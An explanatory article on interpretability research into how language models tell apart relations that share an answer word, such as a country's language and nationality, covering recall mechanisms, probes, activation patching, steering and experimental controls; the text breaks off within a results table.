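# How language models tell apart questions that share an answer word, such as a country's language and its nationality

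## How a language model gets from a question to a word

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting what comes next in a text. A model continues both "The official language of France is" and "A person from France is" with "French", although the answer to the first is a language and the answer to the second is a nationality. With Brazil in place of France, the answers should be "Portuguese" and "Brazilian". When the answer is the same word, does anything inside the model still differ between the two prompts, and if so, does that difference affect what the model does?

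A fact such as "the official language of France is French" has three parts: a subject (France), a relation (official language) and an answer (French). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, similarly divide the fact that Miles Davis plays the trumpet, with "plays the instrument" as the relation. Other papers call the answer the object or the attribute. The output word is the string that the model produces, and the same string can express two answers, as "French" does for a language and a nationality.

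### Tokens, layers and scores

Nearly all current chatbots run on transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Different models split text in different places. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 28 layers, and the newer Llama 3.1 8B has 32. Each layer revises the vector at every position in the text. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

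A layer revises a hidden state by adding to it. Attention heads bring in information from elsewhere in the text. Each head gives a weight to its own position and to every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of what those positions hold; later positions are out of its reach. A feed-forward layer (many papers write "MLP") transforms the state at each position separately, with no access to the others. If h is the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ, a is the combined contribution of the attention heads and m that of the feed-forward layer, then

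h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ − 1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ).

A language model predicts the next word at the final token of the prompt. It uses that token's hidden state after the top layer to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-J), then converts the scores into probabilities. In the simplest setting, it outputs the most probable token. In a chatbot, the final token of the prompt may not be part of the question, because the software adds formatting markers around the user's text. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore measure at the final input token, wherever the question ends.

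Both France prompts end in "is", so before the first layer, the last position holds the same vector in both, apart from any encoding of its place in the sentence. That vector contains no information about France or languages, so attention has to bring whatever distinguishes the two questions to that position. After the top layer, the output is "French" for both prompts as long as that token scores highest in each. The second-highest token might be "Breton" for the language prompt and "European" for the nationality prompt. The hidden states can therefore differ even after the top layer, though the output word is the same.

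### The three-stage account of recall

Much of the later work on how models recall facts builds on *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). They studied GPT-J and the older GPT-2, using about 1,200 facts per model that the model already completed correctly. Their main example is "Beats Music is owned by", which leads to "Apple", but the France prompt can illustrate the same steps.

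A model begins recalling facts at the subject of the question. The early feed-forward layers add many attributes of France to the hidden state at "France", whether or not the prompt calls for them. To test this, Geva and colleagues converted subjects' hidden states into vocabulary scores, as the model does at its last layer, and inspected the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Iron Man, these included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. When the researchers cancelled the early feed-forward updates in GPT-2, that share fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they cancelled attention updates. They acknowledge that the conversion into words is only approximate, especially in early layers, but it is hard to explain the effect of cancelling the updates that way.

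Meanwhile, the relation has to reach the last position. Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the words outside the subject, over a few neighbouring layers at a time. This lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35 to 45% at the layers where blocking had the most effect. Blocking attention to the subject's words instead lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect occurred in higher layers.

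The last stage is extraction. Attention heads at the last position, which by now holds information about the relation, draw the requested attribute out of the subject's enriched state. For 68% of the GPT-2 facts, the top word in the attention update to the last position matched the model's output in at least one layer. Feed-forward updates matched it for only 31%. In the cases where attention extracted the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words readable from the subject's state, so the heads were not just copying that state's top word.

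Some of the extracting heads are directly relevant to the French case. Geva and colleagues looked for pairs of input and output words that a head's parameters link. One head in GPT-2 links Finland to "Finnish" and Australia to "Australians". Another links Haiti to the nationality "Haitian", Israel to the language "Hebrew" and Korea to the capital "Seoul". A single head could therefore supply "French" to both prompts. Analyzing the parameters alone can't confirm or rule this out, because the analysis applies the head to bare token vectors rather than the enriched states it receives in a real run.

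Word order also affects where the model's states for the two questions can differ. In both France prompts, the words for the relation come first, so the state at "France" can carry information about which question is being asked. If the prompts began with "France", the state there would be identical for both, because later words can't influence it. Geva and colleagues tested both orders and found that subject information reached the last position in the same range of layers. Blocking the relation's words disrupted the model's predictions more, and across more layers, when those words came first. They attribute this to GPT-style models depending heavily on the first token of a text, whatever it is.

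### What later work kept and changed

The broad outline has held up, though the details have become much more complicated. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) still describes as canonical the view that subject information gathers at the subject's last token and attention carries the relation to later positions.

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that the model Pythia-2.8B reaches an answer by adding up several partial contributions, many of which could not produce it alone. Some attention heads attend mainly to the subject and raise the scores of its attributes regardless of the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads attend mainly to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as a range of countries. Mixed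 heads do both, and feed-forward layers also promote answers of the right kind. The correct word gets the highest score because the contributions overlap on it. If a subject head raises the score of "French" whenever France appears, it does so whether the prompt is about the country's language or its nationality, so only the other contributions can reflect that difference.

Whether the claim about early feed-forward layers holds depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models by corrupting the subject's name with noise, then restoring one component at a time to see which brought the answer back. In GPT and Llama models, the early feed-forward layers mattered most, as in 2023. In models built on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. The evidence for Qwen is mixed, because a second test,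 which cut those attention layers out of the restored computation, barely changed the result. Choe and colleagues judged that test too weak and replaced it with one that sets a component's output to zero. The results of this replacement agreed with those of the first test.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines how long enrichment takes. The researchers froze the subject's hidden state at a given layer, fed it to all higher layers, and searched for the earliest layer at which the model still produced the right word. On average this was between layers 4 and 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and at about layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, early enough to fit the original account. But a typical fact needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and for about 80% of facts a second, deeper set of layers could do the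 same job when the researchers forced the model to use it. It is not known whether the model uses these backup layers in an ordinary run. In 44% of the Llama cases, the finished state did not bring the answer back without help from earlier layers, so the account in which enrichment comes first and extraction follows is too simple for those facts.

The relation in a prompt helps determine which attention heads carry information from the subject to the last position, and those heads matter for the answer. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Changing the relation shifted the last position's attention to the subject from some heads to others, far more than changing the year did. The researchers then took the 10% of heads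 whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation, and removed what those heads carried from the subject to the last position. This changed the model's top word in 52 to 67% of prompts, compared with 8 to 12% when they did the same to comparable heads chosen at random.

Niwa and colleagues also found a second route, which the 2023 account lacks. The last position attends directly to the year, and late feed-forward layers use that signal to favor the right club. Their results cover one dataset of time-dependent facts and one English prompt format, so it is unclear how far this route extends to facts that need no date, such as France's language.

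Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, describe this process as a function call. In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, they treat early states at the subject's tokens as the input, early states at the relation's tokens as the function, and late states at the last position as the returned value. Whatever this analogy implies about how models store facts, it can describe the French problem. The language and nationality functions both return "French" for the input "France", and the returned value may or may not keep a trace of which function produced it.

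### Three tools: probes, patching and steering

Researchers can examine a hidden state by reading it or by changing it. To read it, they train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that predicts some property from hidden states or from the contributions that make them up. Popovič and Färber trained probes to recognise a relation from what each attention head adds just before the answer. After training on five examples of each of five relations, the best probes identified the right relation about 91% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A successful probe shows that information about the property is present in the model's states.

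Being able to read information from a model's hidden state does not show that the model uses it. Wei and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct which continent a country is in. They isolated a component of the hidden state that indicated which country the question was about, then deleted or reversed it. In some layers, they could read the component, but changing it did not yet affect the continent information that formed later. In a related test with two countries in one prompt, the pattern across layers differed between Qwen, Gemma and Llama, so layer numbers from one model may not apply to another.

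In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt, the donor, save a hidden state, and write it over the corresponding state while the model processes another prompt, the receiver. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the donor is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the receiver is "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the patched state carried enough information to change the answer. Patching can show that a difference between two states affects the output, but a whole hidden state holds many pieces of information at once, and the result does not show which of them changed the answer.

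Steering is more selective than replacing a state. Researchers add a vector to the state, often the average difference between the states of two groups of prompts. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) built such vectors from prompts with the same subject and different relations. Adding them in the middle layers, where the relation takes effect before the subject does, moved the output to the intended answer in 62 to 77% of cases across four models, compared with at most 1.5% for random vectors. Steering can show that one direction in the space of hidden states is enough to shift the output towards a different relation.

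Patching and steering count as successful only if the output changes, so France is a poor test case because its language and nationality are both "French". If we copy the last position's state from the language prompt into the nationality prompt, the model should print "French" whether the copy transferred the relation, the answer or nothing. With Brazil, we could at least see the output change from "Brazilian" to "Portuguese".

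## What it means for two questions to have the same answer

"The same answer" can mean the same output word, the same sense of that word, the same thing the word refers to, or the same proposition (the claim that a question and its answer make together).

"French" the language and "French" the nationality share only the output word. A word can also have the same meaning in two answers but refer to different things. For example, the currencies of the United States and Canada are both called the "dollar", which means a unit of money in each case, but they are different currencies.

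"What is the capital of France?" and "What is the largest city in France?" are both answered by "Paris", but the full answers express different propositions. If Marseille outgrew Paris, only the second answer would change. Questions that share an answer can also be about different subjects. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, put 2,256 questions with recurring answers to four models to compute answer centroids, the average hidden states of questions that get the same answer. "Argentina" can be the country of a person's citizenship, the country a town is in, or the country a film comes from. The word, its sense and the country are the same in each case, although the questions are almost unrelated.

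Two questions share a proposition only if one rewords the other. Rana's set also includes such pairs, for example a plain question about Aníbal Ponce's citizenship and a chattier version that opens with a greeting.

Different output words can also express the same proposition. The answer key of *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both "Beijing" and "Peking" as correct for China's capital, and both "Mandarin" and "Chinese" for its language. So China's language and nationality share an answer word only if the model outputs "Chinese" for the language.

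These distinctions affect what an experiment can prove. If a model's hidden states differ between the two France questions, the difference might encode which relation the prompt is about. Or it might reflect only that the answers differ, since one is a language and the other a nationality. In the Paris example, both answers are the same city, so a difference between the hidden states is harder to attribute to the answer.

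### Matched pairs and diverging subjects

A matched pair is two relations that give the same output word for many of the same subjects. Language and nationality are a matched pair, though they don't give the same word for every country.

| Subject | Official language | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| France | French | French |
| Japan | Japanese | Japanese |
| Germany | German | German |
| Brazil | Portuguese | Brazilian |
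| Egypt | Arabic | Egyptian |
| Austria | German | Austrian |

For France, Japan and Germany, the relations coincide. Brazil, Egypt and Austria are diverging subjects.

Subjects whose language and nationality share a word, such as France, hold the output constant. A probe that separates language prompts from nationality prompts about Brazil and Egypt may only have learned to tell "Portuguese" and "Arabic" from "Brazilian" and "Egyptian", the words the model is about to produce. That can't explain a probe that separates the two prompts about France, because the model is about to produce "French" both times. Germany and Austria allow a further check, since a probe that responds to the word "German" would group both Germany prompts with the prompt about Austria's language, while one that responds to the relation would group the two language prompts and leave out the one about German nationality.

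When both questions have the same answer for a subject, a correct answer doesn't show which relation the model is applying. A model that treated every nationality question as a question about language would still correctly answer "French" for France. Its error would show only on a subject whose answers differ, such as Brazil, where the language is Portuguese and the nationality is Brazilian.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, ran into this problem with capitals and largest cities. If a country's capital is also its largest city, both relations have the same answer, and a correct output does not show which relation produced it. Only 9 of the 18 countries that their benchmark included for both relations had a capital that was not the largest city, so the researchers tried 22 more such countries. The model OLMo-3-7B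 answered both questions correctly for all of the original 9 and for 13 of the additions. For the other nine, it gave the same city twice, although the correct answers differ. For example, it named Ecuador's capital as its largest city, and Burundi's largest city as its capital. Researchers therefore have to sort subjects by the model's answers as well as by the facts.

Activation patching can combine a country whose language and nationality share a word, such as France, with one where they differ, such as Brazil. Suppose a researcher copies a state from a prompt asking for the language of France into a prompt asking for Brazilian nationality. If the model then outputs "Portuguese", the patch transferred the language relation and the model applied it to Brazil. If it outputs "French", the patch copied the donor prompt's answer, and if it outputs "Brazilian", the patch had no visible effect.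 The researcher can then repeat the patch with a donor prompt that asks for French nationality. Without patching, both donor prompts would produce "French". If one changes the output to "Portuguese" and the other leaves it at "Brazilian", the two donor states differ in a way that the model can use. Agarwal applied similar logic to capitals and languages. One of his controls copies a state from a prompt about Japan's language into a prompt about France's capital, so that "French" indicates a transferred relation and "Japanese" a copied answer.

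### When examples do not settle the question

So far, each prompt has stated its relation in words. Researchers often let examples do this instead. In their main measurements, Rohweder and colleagues give the model eight pairs of subject and answer, one per line, followed by a new subject, and they take the model's next token as its answer. This can go wrong with a matched pair. Consider the prompt

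France: French; Japan: Japanese; Brazil:

The examples fit both language and nationality, so the prompt does not determine which question is being asked. "Portuguese" and "Brazilian" are therefore both reasonable continuations.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis, makes this precise. Let r be the relation behind the examples. Then, if the choice of countries gives nothing away,

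P(r | examples) ∝ P(r) × P(French | France, r) × P(Japanese | Japan, r).

The last two factors are close to 1 whether r is language or nationality, so the examples leave the odds between the two relations almost unchanged. Adding Germany, Italy and Poland would not help distinguish them, since each contributes another factor close to 1 for both relations. One example from a country whose language and nationality are different words would be enough, because "Egypt: Arabic" gives the nationality relation a factor close to 0.

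The two examples also fit other relations, such as the adjective for things that come from a country, as in "French cheese". For Brazil, both that adjective and the nationality are "Brazilian". An output of "Brazilian" therefore rules out language but leaves at least two possible relations, so it is less informative than "Portuguese".

If the prompt ends in "Germany:" instead of "Brazil:", all of these relations give "German", so the output doesn't show which one the model used. The model may not have used just one. It could have given some weight to several, or relied on a loose association between countries and words that resemble their names. A vector extracted from such a prompt would be just as ambiguous as the prompt.

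One way out is to vary a single example:

Egypt: Arabic; France: French; Germany:

Egypt: Egyptian; France: French; Germany:

Both prompts should lead to "German", but only the first is a question about languages. This comparison is better controlled than one between two differently worded sentences. But attention heads can still attend to the earlier word, "Arabic" or "Egyptian", so a probe might detect a trace of that word rather than the relation.

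Hernandez and colleagues combine the two methods when they estimate their linear relation decoders, simple formulas that approximate how a model gets from a subject to an answer. Each prompt states the relation in words and follows seven worked examples, which are meant to make the intended answer more likely than other plausible continuations.

### What else can differ between the prompts

Even with the right subjects, the hidden states for two questions can differ for reasons that have little to do with how a model handles relations.

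The most obvious difference between two such questions is their wording. "Official language" and "a person from" are different words, so the states at those words will differ in any model that reads them. A program that only counted words could tell the two prompts apart every time. Researchers can control for this by phrasing each relation in several ways, training a probe on some phrasings and testing it on the others. Rana tests whether answers change with the phrasing by asking about each fact in up to three wordings, the extra ones written by a language model that was not shown the answer. Keeping the rest of the sentence fixed also helps. Agarwal's prompts are "The capital of X is" and "The official language of X is", which differ only in the name of the relation. "The nationality of someone from France is" would match the language prompt better than "A person from France is".

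The better-matched prompt also reduces a grammatical difference. "French" is a noun when it names the language and an adjective in "A person from France is French", so a probe could be detecting the part of speech. If the prompt asks for the noun for a citizen of France, the answer becomes "Frenchman" or "Frenchwoman", which no longer matches the word for the language. Other countries use the same word for the noun and the adjective. For Afghanistan, the CIA's *Field Listing* of nationality terms gives "Afghan" as both.

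A model may also compute information about words beyond the next one. A sentence about a language could continue with the number of its speakers, and a sentence about a person with where they live. If the state at the last position contains that information, it will differ between two prompts that both produce "French". Asking for a one-word answer should make the likely continuations more alike.

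The answers to a matched pair of questions can also differ in kind, like languages and nationalities, and the state may reflect the kind of answer the question calls for. Questions about capitals and largest cities avoid this problem because both answers are cities. Rohweder and colleagues point out that a person's father and mother would make an even stronger test. Their dataset lists both parents for 748 people, and the kind of answer does not reveal the relation. They couldn't use this pair because the linear relation decoders they were studying almost never produced the right names.

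Answers that span several tokens cause another problem, because many experiments, including those of Hernandez and colleagues, score only the first token. Two different answers can then seem to match. Among the 69 universities in one of the relations that Rohweder and colleagues examined, 29 begin with "University", and a model that outputs that word gets credit for any of them. A correct answer can also be marked wrong, as "Delhi" was when the expected answer was "New Delhi". Rohweder and colleagues found the most extreme case in two relations about the years in which presidents were born or elected. Their model treated the space before a year as a separate token, so an approximation of the model appeared to match it on every president when both had produced only a space. Once the researchers moved the space into the prompt, agreement fell to 74% for birth years and 79% for election years.

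Finally, a model may guess one answer from the other, just as a person who knows only that someone is Danish can guess that they speak Danish. The model could answer the language question with the country's adjective, without retrieving anything about languages. This shortcut gives the right word for France, Japan and Germany, but Austria would reveal it, because the model would answer "Austrian". The errors that Rohweder and colleagues found for Ecuador and Burundi fit this pattern, although they don't establish that the model derived one city from the other. When the questions are about people, a Japanese-sounding name can also hint at both a language and a nationality, which is one reason Rana compares the model's states with a baseline that uses only the spelling of the question.

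### Where to find matched pairs

Three widely used datasets contain some of what a language–nationality test needs, but none has questions about both the language and the nationality of the same subjects.

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced what became known as the Google analogy set. Its 14 types of word pair include countries with their nationality adjectives, capitals with countries, and countries with currencies, but not countries with languages. The two example nationality pairs in the paper are Switzerland with "Swiss" and Cambodia with "Cambodian". Both countries would be diverging subjects, since there is no Swiss language in the relevant sense and Cambodia's official language is Khmer. Mikolov and colleagues class nationality adjectives as syntactic, along with plurals and past tenses, but class capitals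 and currencies as semantic. This fits the worry that a model could get from "France" to "French" by word formation alone.

The set was a test for word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector wherever it occurs. "French" the language and "French" the nationality have the same vector, so the original method can't distinguish them. The country list is still useful for prompts. It contains only single words, which avoids some problems with longer names, though a language model may still split a single word into several tokens.

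The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), introduced in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016), has 50 pairs for each of 40 relations. It pairs countries with their languages (Bolivia, Spanish) but people with their nationalities (Lincoln, American), so comparing these two categories would change the subject as well as the relation. The natural fix is to take the countries and languages from BATS and the nationality adjectives from the Google set, and to keep the countries that appear in both. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) reports results by category for both sets, but it tests word vectors and does not pair the two relations.

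Countries with several languages need care in any such combination. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, extended BATS to 100 pairs per relation and discuss India, which they pair with Hindi, Malayalam and English. None of these matches "Indian", so India's language and nationality answers differ whichever language a model gives. Finland is less clear-cut because its national languages are Finnish and Swedish, and only Finnish matches the nationality.

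The dataset of Hernandez and colleagues has 47 relations. It covers the languages, capitals and largest cities of countries, with 24 examples of each, as well as the native languages of 919 people. It has no nationality relation, so it can supply pairs like the capital and largest city of France, but not the two meanings of "French". Researchers could add a nationality question for the 919 people. Rohweder and colleagues used a subset of 100 of them, of whom 69 were French speakers, so there would be plenty of people whose language and nationality share an answer, but perhaps few for whom the answers differ, such as French-speaking Belgians.

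Rana's questions also come close to sharing an answer. They ask for the language of some people and the citizenship of others, but the answer to a citizenship question is a country's name, so the output words are "French" and "France" and don't match. Agarwal's prompts may need the least change, because they already ask for the official language of 33 countries and a nationality prompt in the same form would complete the pair.

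## When a difference between internal states counts as a distinction

The two France prompts use different words, and a language model almost never gives two different texts exactly the same hidden state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the last position after the top layer. A researcher who finds that the two prompts' states differ has therefore learned nothing about how the model handles languages or nationalities, since a prompt and a misspelled copy of it would also give different states.

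### Why different prompts get different states

The theorem covers transformers that read text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The model's components must be real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness in which a power series gives a function's values around any point. Attention and common activation functions such as GELU meet this condition. The parameters must start at random values from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and training must use a finite number of gradient descent steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the probability that any two different prompts end in the same state is zero.

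The proof starts with two prompts, s and s′. Let r(s; θ) be the last state for s in a model with parameters θ, and consider the squared distance

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

Because every component is real-analytic, h is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, which a random draw of the parameters has zero probability of hitting. Finding one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by making an attention head at the last position put almost all its weight on the first token where the prompts differ. They then show that gradient descent can't collapse a region of parameter space that has volume onto the set where h is zero, so training does not undo the result.

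Exceptions have to be engineered, for example by giving two words in the vocabulary identical starting vectors. The proof also doesn't cover models whose parameters have been rounded to save memory. To check real models, the researchers compared the last states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no identical states in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They found no identical states in models with rounded parameters either. The mapping can also be reversed. Given the states at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small, an algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error.

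The proof also applies before training, so a network with random parameters, which has no information about France, already gives the two France prompts different states. The theorem doesn't set a minimum size for the difference or imply that later layers respond to it. It is more useful when a probe can't find the relation in the last state, because it rules out the explanation that the information in the prompt was lost.

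### Four claims about the same two prompts

"The model distinguishes the two questions" can mean four things, from weakest to strongest:

1. Difference: the hidden states for the two prompts are not identical.
2. Readability: a probe can tell from the hidden state whether the prompt asks for a language or a nationality.
3. Generalization: the same probe also works for countries and wordings outside its training data.
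4. Use: changing what the probe reads changes the model's answer from one relation to the other.

Each claim normally presupposes the ones before it, although some function vectors steer a model even when researchers can't decode the task from them.

### A two-coordinate example

Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show how states can group by answer and still keep the relations apart. Suppose the first coordinate depends on the answer word and the second on the relation:

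language(France) = (3, 1)

nationality(France) = (3, −1)

language(Japan) = (−3, 1)

nationality(Japan) = (−3, −1)

The distance between the two France states is √(0² + 2²) = 2. Their cosine is (3 × 3 + 1 × (−1)) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8, on a scale from −1 for vectors in opposite directions to 1 for vectors in the same direction. The other pairs have the following distances and cosines.

| Pair | What they share | Distance | Cosine |
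|---|---|---|---|
| language(France), nationality(France) | Answer word | 2 | 0.8 |
| language(France), language(Japan) | Relation | 6 | −0.8 |
| language(France), nationality(Japan) | Neither | 6.3 | −1 |

By either measure, the nearest neighbour of every state is the one with the same answer word. The answer coordinate accounts for 90% of the variance, so a clustering algorithm would put the France states in one group and the Japan states in the other. Yet a probe can identify the relation every time from the sign of the second coordinate alone. High similarity between the two France states is therefore not evidence that the model has merged the questions. Similarly, Rana's questions about people, towns and films cluster by the country that answers them, but this does not show whether the relation can still be identified within each cluster.

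Subtracting each answer's centroid from its states makes the relation easier to see. The centroids are (3, 0) for "French" and (−3, 0) for "Japanese", so subtraction leaves (0, 1) for both language prompts and (0, −1) for both nationality prompts. The cosine between the two France states changes from 0.8 to −1, and the cosine between the two language states changes from −0.8 to 1.

In the example, a probe trained on France also works on Japan. If the two Japan states were swapped, with language(Japan) at (−3, −1) and nationality(Japan) at (−3, 1), the probe would get both Japan prompts wrong. The two questions would be as far apart within each country as before, but no straight line would separate both language prompts from both nationality prompts. The model would have a separate difference for each country and no common direction for "language".

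The size of the difference matters too, because real states vary for many reasons besides answer and relation. If this other variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the second coordinate, the probe is wrong about 2% of the time when the relation values are 1 and −1, but 42% of the time, barely better than guessing, when they are 0.1 and −0.1.

None of this shows whether the model uses the second coordinate. If later layers computed the output from the first coordinate alone, a probe could read the relation perfectly even though the relation had no effect on the answer.

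### Controls for reading a relation

If all we know is that two internal states differ, the only useful comparison is between the size of that difference and the size of others. If rewording the language question changes the state as much as switching to the nationality question does, we can't use the distance to tell whether the model distinguishes the two relations.

A probe needs stricter controls, because it can fit almost any labels. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a linear probe trained on 200 prompts can usually separate two classes perfectly even when the labels are random. Researchers therefore test the probe on prompts it wasn't trained on, and repeat the procedure with shuffled labels. A probe trained on shuffled labels should get about 50% right on a two-way choice. A higher score points to a flaw in the procedure, such as near-duplicates of the training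 prompts in the test set, or reporting only the best-scoring of the 32 layers.

Shuffling the labels can't reveal whether a probe relies only on the prompt's wording, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the words. Detecting this requires a text-only baseline, a classifier that is given the prompt's words but no hidden states. If each relation always comes with its own words, this baseline is perfect, and a perfect probe may show only that the hidden state at the last position contains information about one of those words.

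Such traces are easy to find. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, took mathematical word problems and made ten copies of each that differed only in the last digit of one number. Across four models, an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt identified that digit only 12 to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Merin then subtracted the average state of each set of copies, much as the example above subtracts an answer centroid. In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times, accuracy rose to 92 to 97%. The same method identified a color word in an irrelevant added sentence 99 to 100% of the time.

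These results weaken the evidence from both failed and successful probes. An ordinary probe can miss information that is demonstrably present, and a successful one may be detecting the input rather than anything the model has computed from it. For example, a probe that separates the France prompts at the final "is" could be detecting information left over from the word "language". The subtraction requires all the variants of a prompt, so it can show that a trace exists but can't classify a new prompt by itself.

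Testing a probe on new wordings, which is necessary anyway to show that it generalizes, makes word counts of little use. For example, a probe trained on "The official language of X is" and "The nationality of someone from X is" could be tested on "People in X mostly speak" and "A citizen of X is". A stronger text-only baseline would use fixed word vectors, since those for "speak" and "language" are already similar. If the probe also beats that baseline, its success depends on how the model combines the words in context.

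Testing on new subjects matters for the same reason. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to recognise whether two words were synonyms, antonyms, unrelated, or a general and a specific term in either order. They put every pair into the same three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", so the sentence couldn't reveal the relation. No word appeared in both the training and test sets. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes on the best layer reached 98% for antonyms and 74% for synonyms, compared with 20% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the probes generalize to new words. But the prompt contained both words and no question, so the result concerns a different sense of "relation" from the one in the France prompts.

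### Controls for use

Diera and Scherp also changed the model's states by removing a small set of features that were important to the probe, or by adding those features to the states for sentences with unrelated words. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reliably changed the probe's output. They did not measure the model's next word, so the result does not show whether the model's behavior changed.

A model's internal state can contain information that a probe can read but that has no effect on the model's answer. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To answer, the model needs the country, which the prompt never names. At one token, Merin replaced only the part of the state that encoded the country with the same part from another prompt. The answer shifted towards the other country's capital in 79 percentage points more prompt pairs than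 when Merin replaced a random part. At a later token, a probe could still identify the country 92 to 100% of the time, but replacing even the whole state there did not change the answer, because the model had already used the country.

Even when changing an internal state affects the output, the relation may not be the cause. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that seemed to select a computation, such as adding or subtracting clock times. Removing the heads damaged the models' answers, and a probe could read the requested task from the heads' output. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Quirke copied the output of one such head from a time-addition prompt (the donor) into a time-subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.21, but a donor that also asked for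 subtraction raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying general context from the donor prompt rather than the operation.

Quirke uses two other controls that apply directly to matched pairs. The first is a donor with the same answer as the original donor but a different computation. If this donor has the same effect, the patch has moved the answer. The second is a random change of the same size as the patch, which shows how much effect any disturbance of that size would have. He also requires the model's preferred answer to change, because an answer's probability can rise slightly without the model switching tasks.

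Quirke found a direction that separated addition from subtraction inside expressions such as (a + b) × c, and added it while Qwen generated its answer. The operation was easy to decode, but in 32 attempts each way the model never gave the answer the other operation would have produced. This puts the true rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. A second type of expression gave the same result.

Such failures are limited evidence. With the same kind of intervention, a function vector raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it never overrode a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite task. Likewise, an attempt to turn a Brazilian nationality question into a language question could fail simply because the word "nationality" in the prompt was too strong a cue.

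### Choosing the right option or eliminating the wrong ones

Few experiments hold the answer constant and vary what the model has to do. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did so in *StateSwap*. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM-4-9B multiple-choice questions and told them either to reason step by step and pick out the correct options, or to do the same for the wrong options. The question, the options and the answer key stayed the same. They tested the models on 4,607 English questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and 1,015 Chinese questions from the medical benchmark MedQA.

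The researchers added an extra token with no trained meaning to the end of each prompt and recorded the states there. For small blocks of coordinates, they measured the separation between the two instructions by dividing the average difference between paired states by its standard deviation. The states for the two instructions overlapped in early layers, separated clearly in the middle layers, and overlapped more again towards the top layers. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the separation stayed low in every layer.

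This establishes readability only in a weak sense. A text-only baseline would score perfectly, because the paired instructions differ in a word such as "Correct" or "Wrong". Merin's results suggest that such a word would leave a trace in the model's internal states whatever the model did with it. Gao and colleagues did reject some pairs that were even less well matched, such as Chinese and English versions of the same instruction. These were easy to tell apart in both shallow and deep layers, probably because nearly all the words differed. But Gao and colleagues did not train a probe on some wordings and test it on others, so their study does not establish generalization.

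They then swapped the extra token's states between the two prompts for the same question, in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen and 21 to 40 of GLM. They had chosen these layers based only on the separation, using 50 questions outside the test set. Accuracy rose in every case.

| Model and benchmark | Asked for correct options | Asked for wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% |
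| Qwen, MedQA | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% |
| GLM, MedQA | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% |

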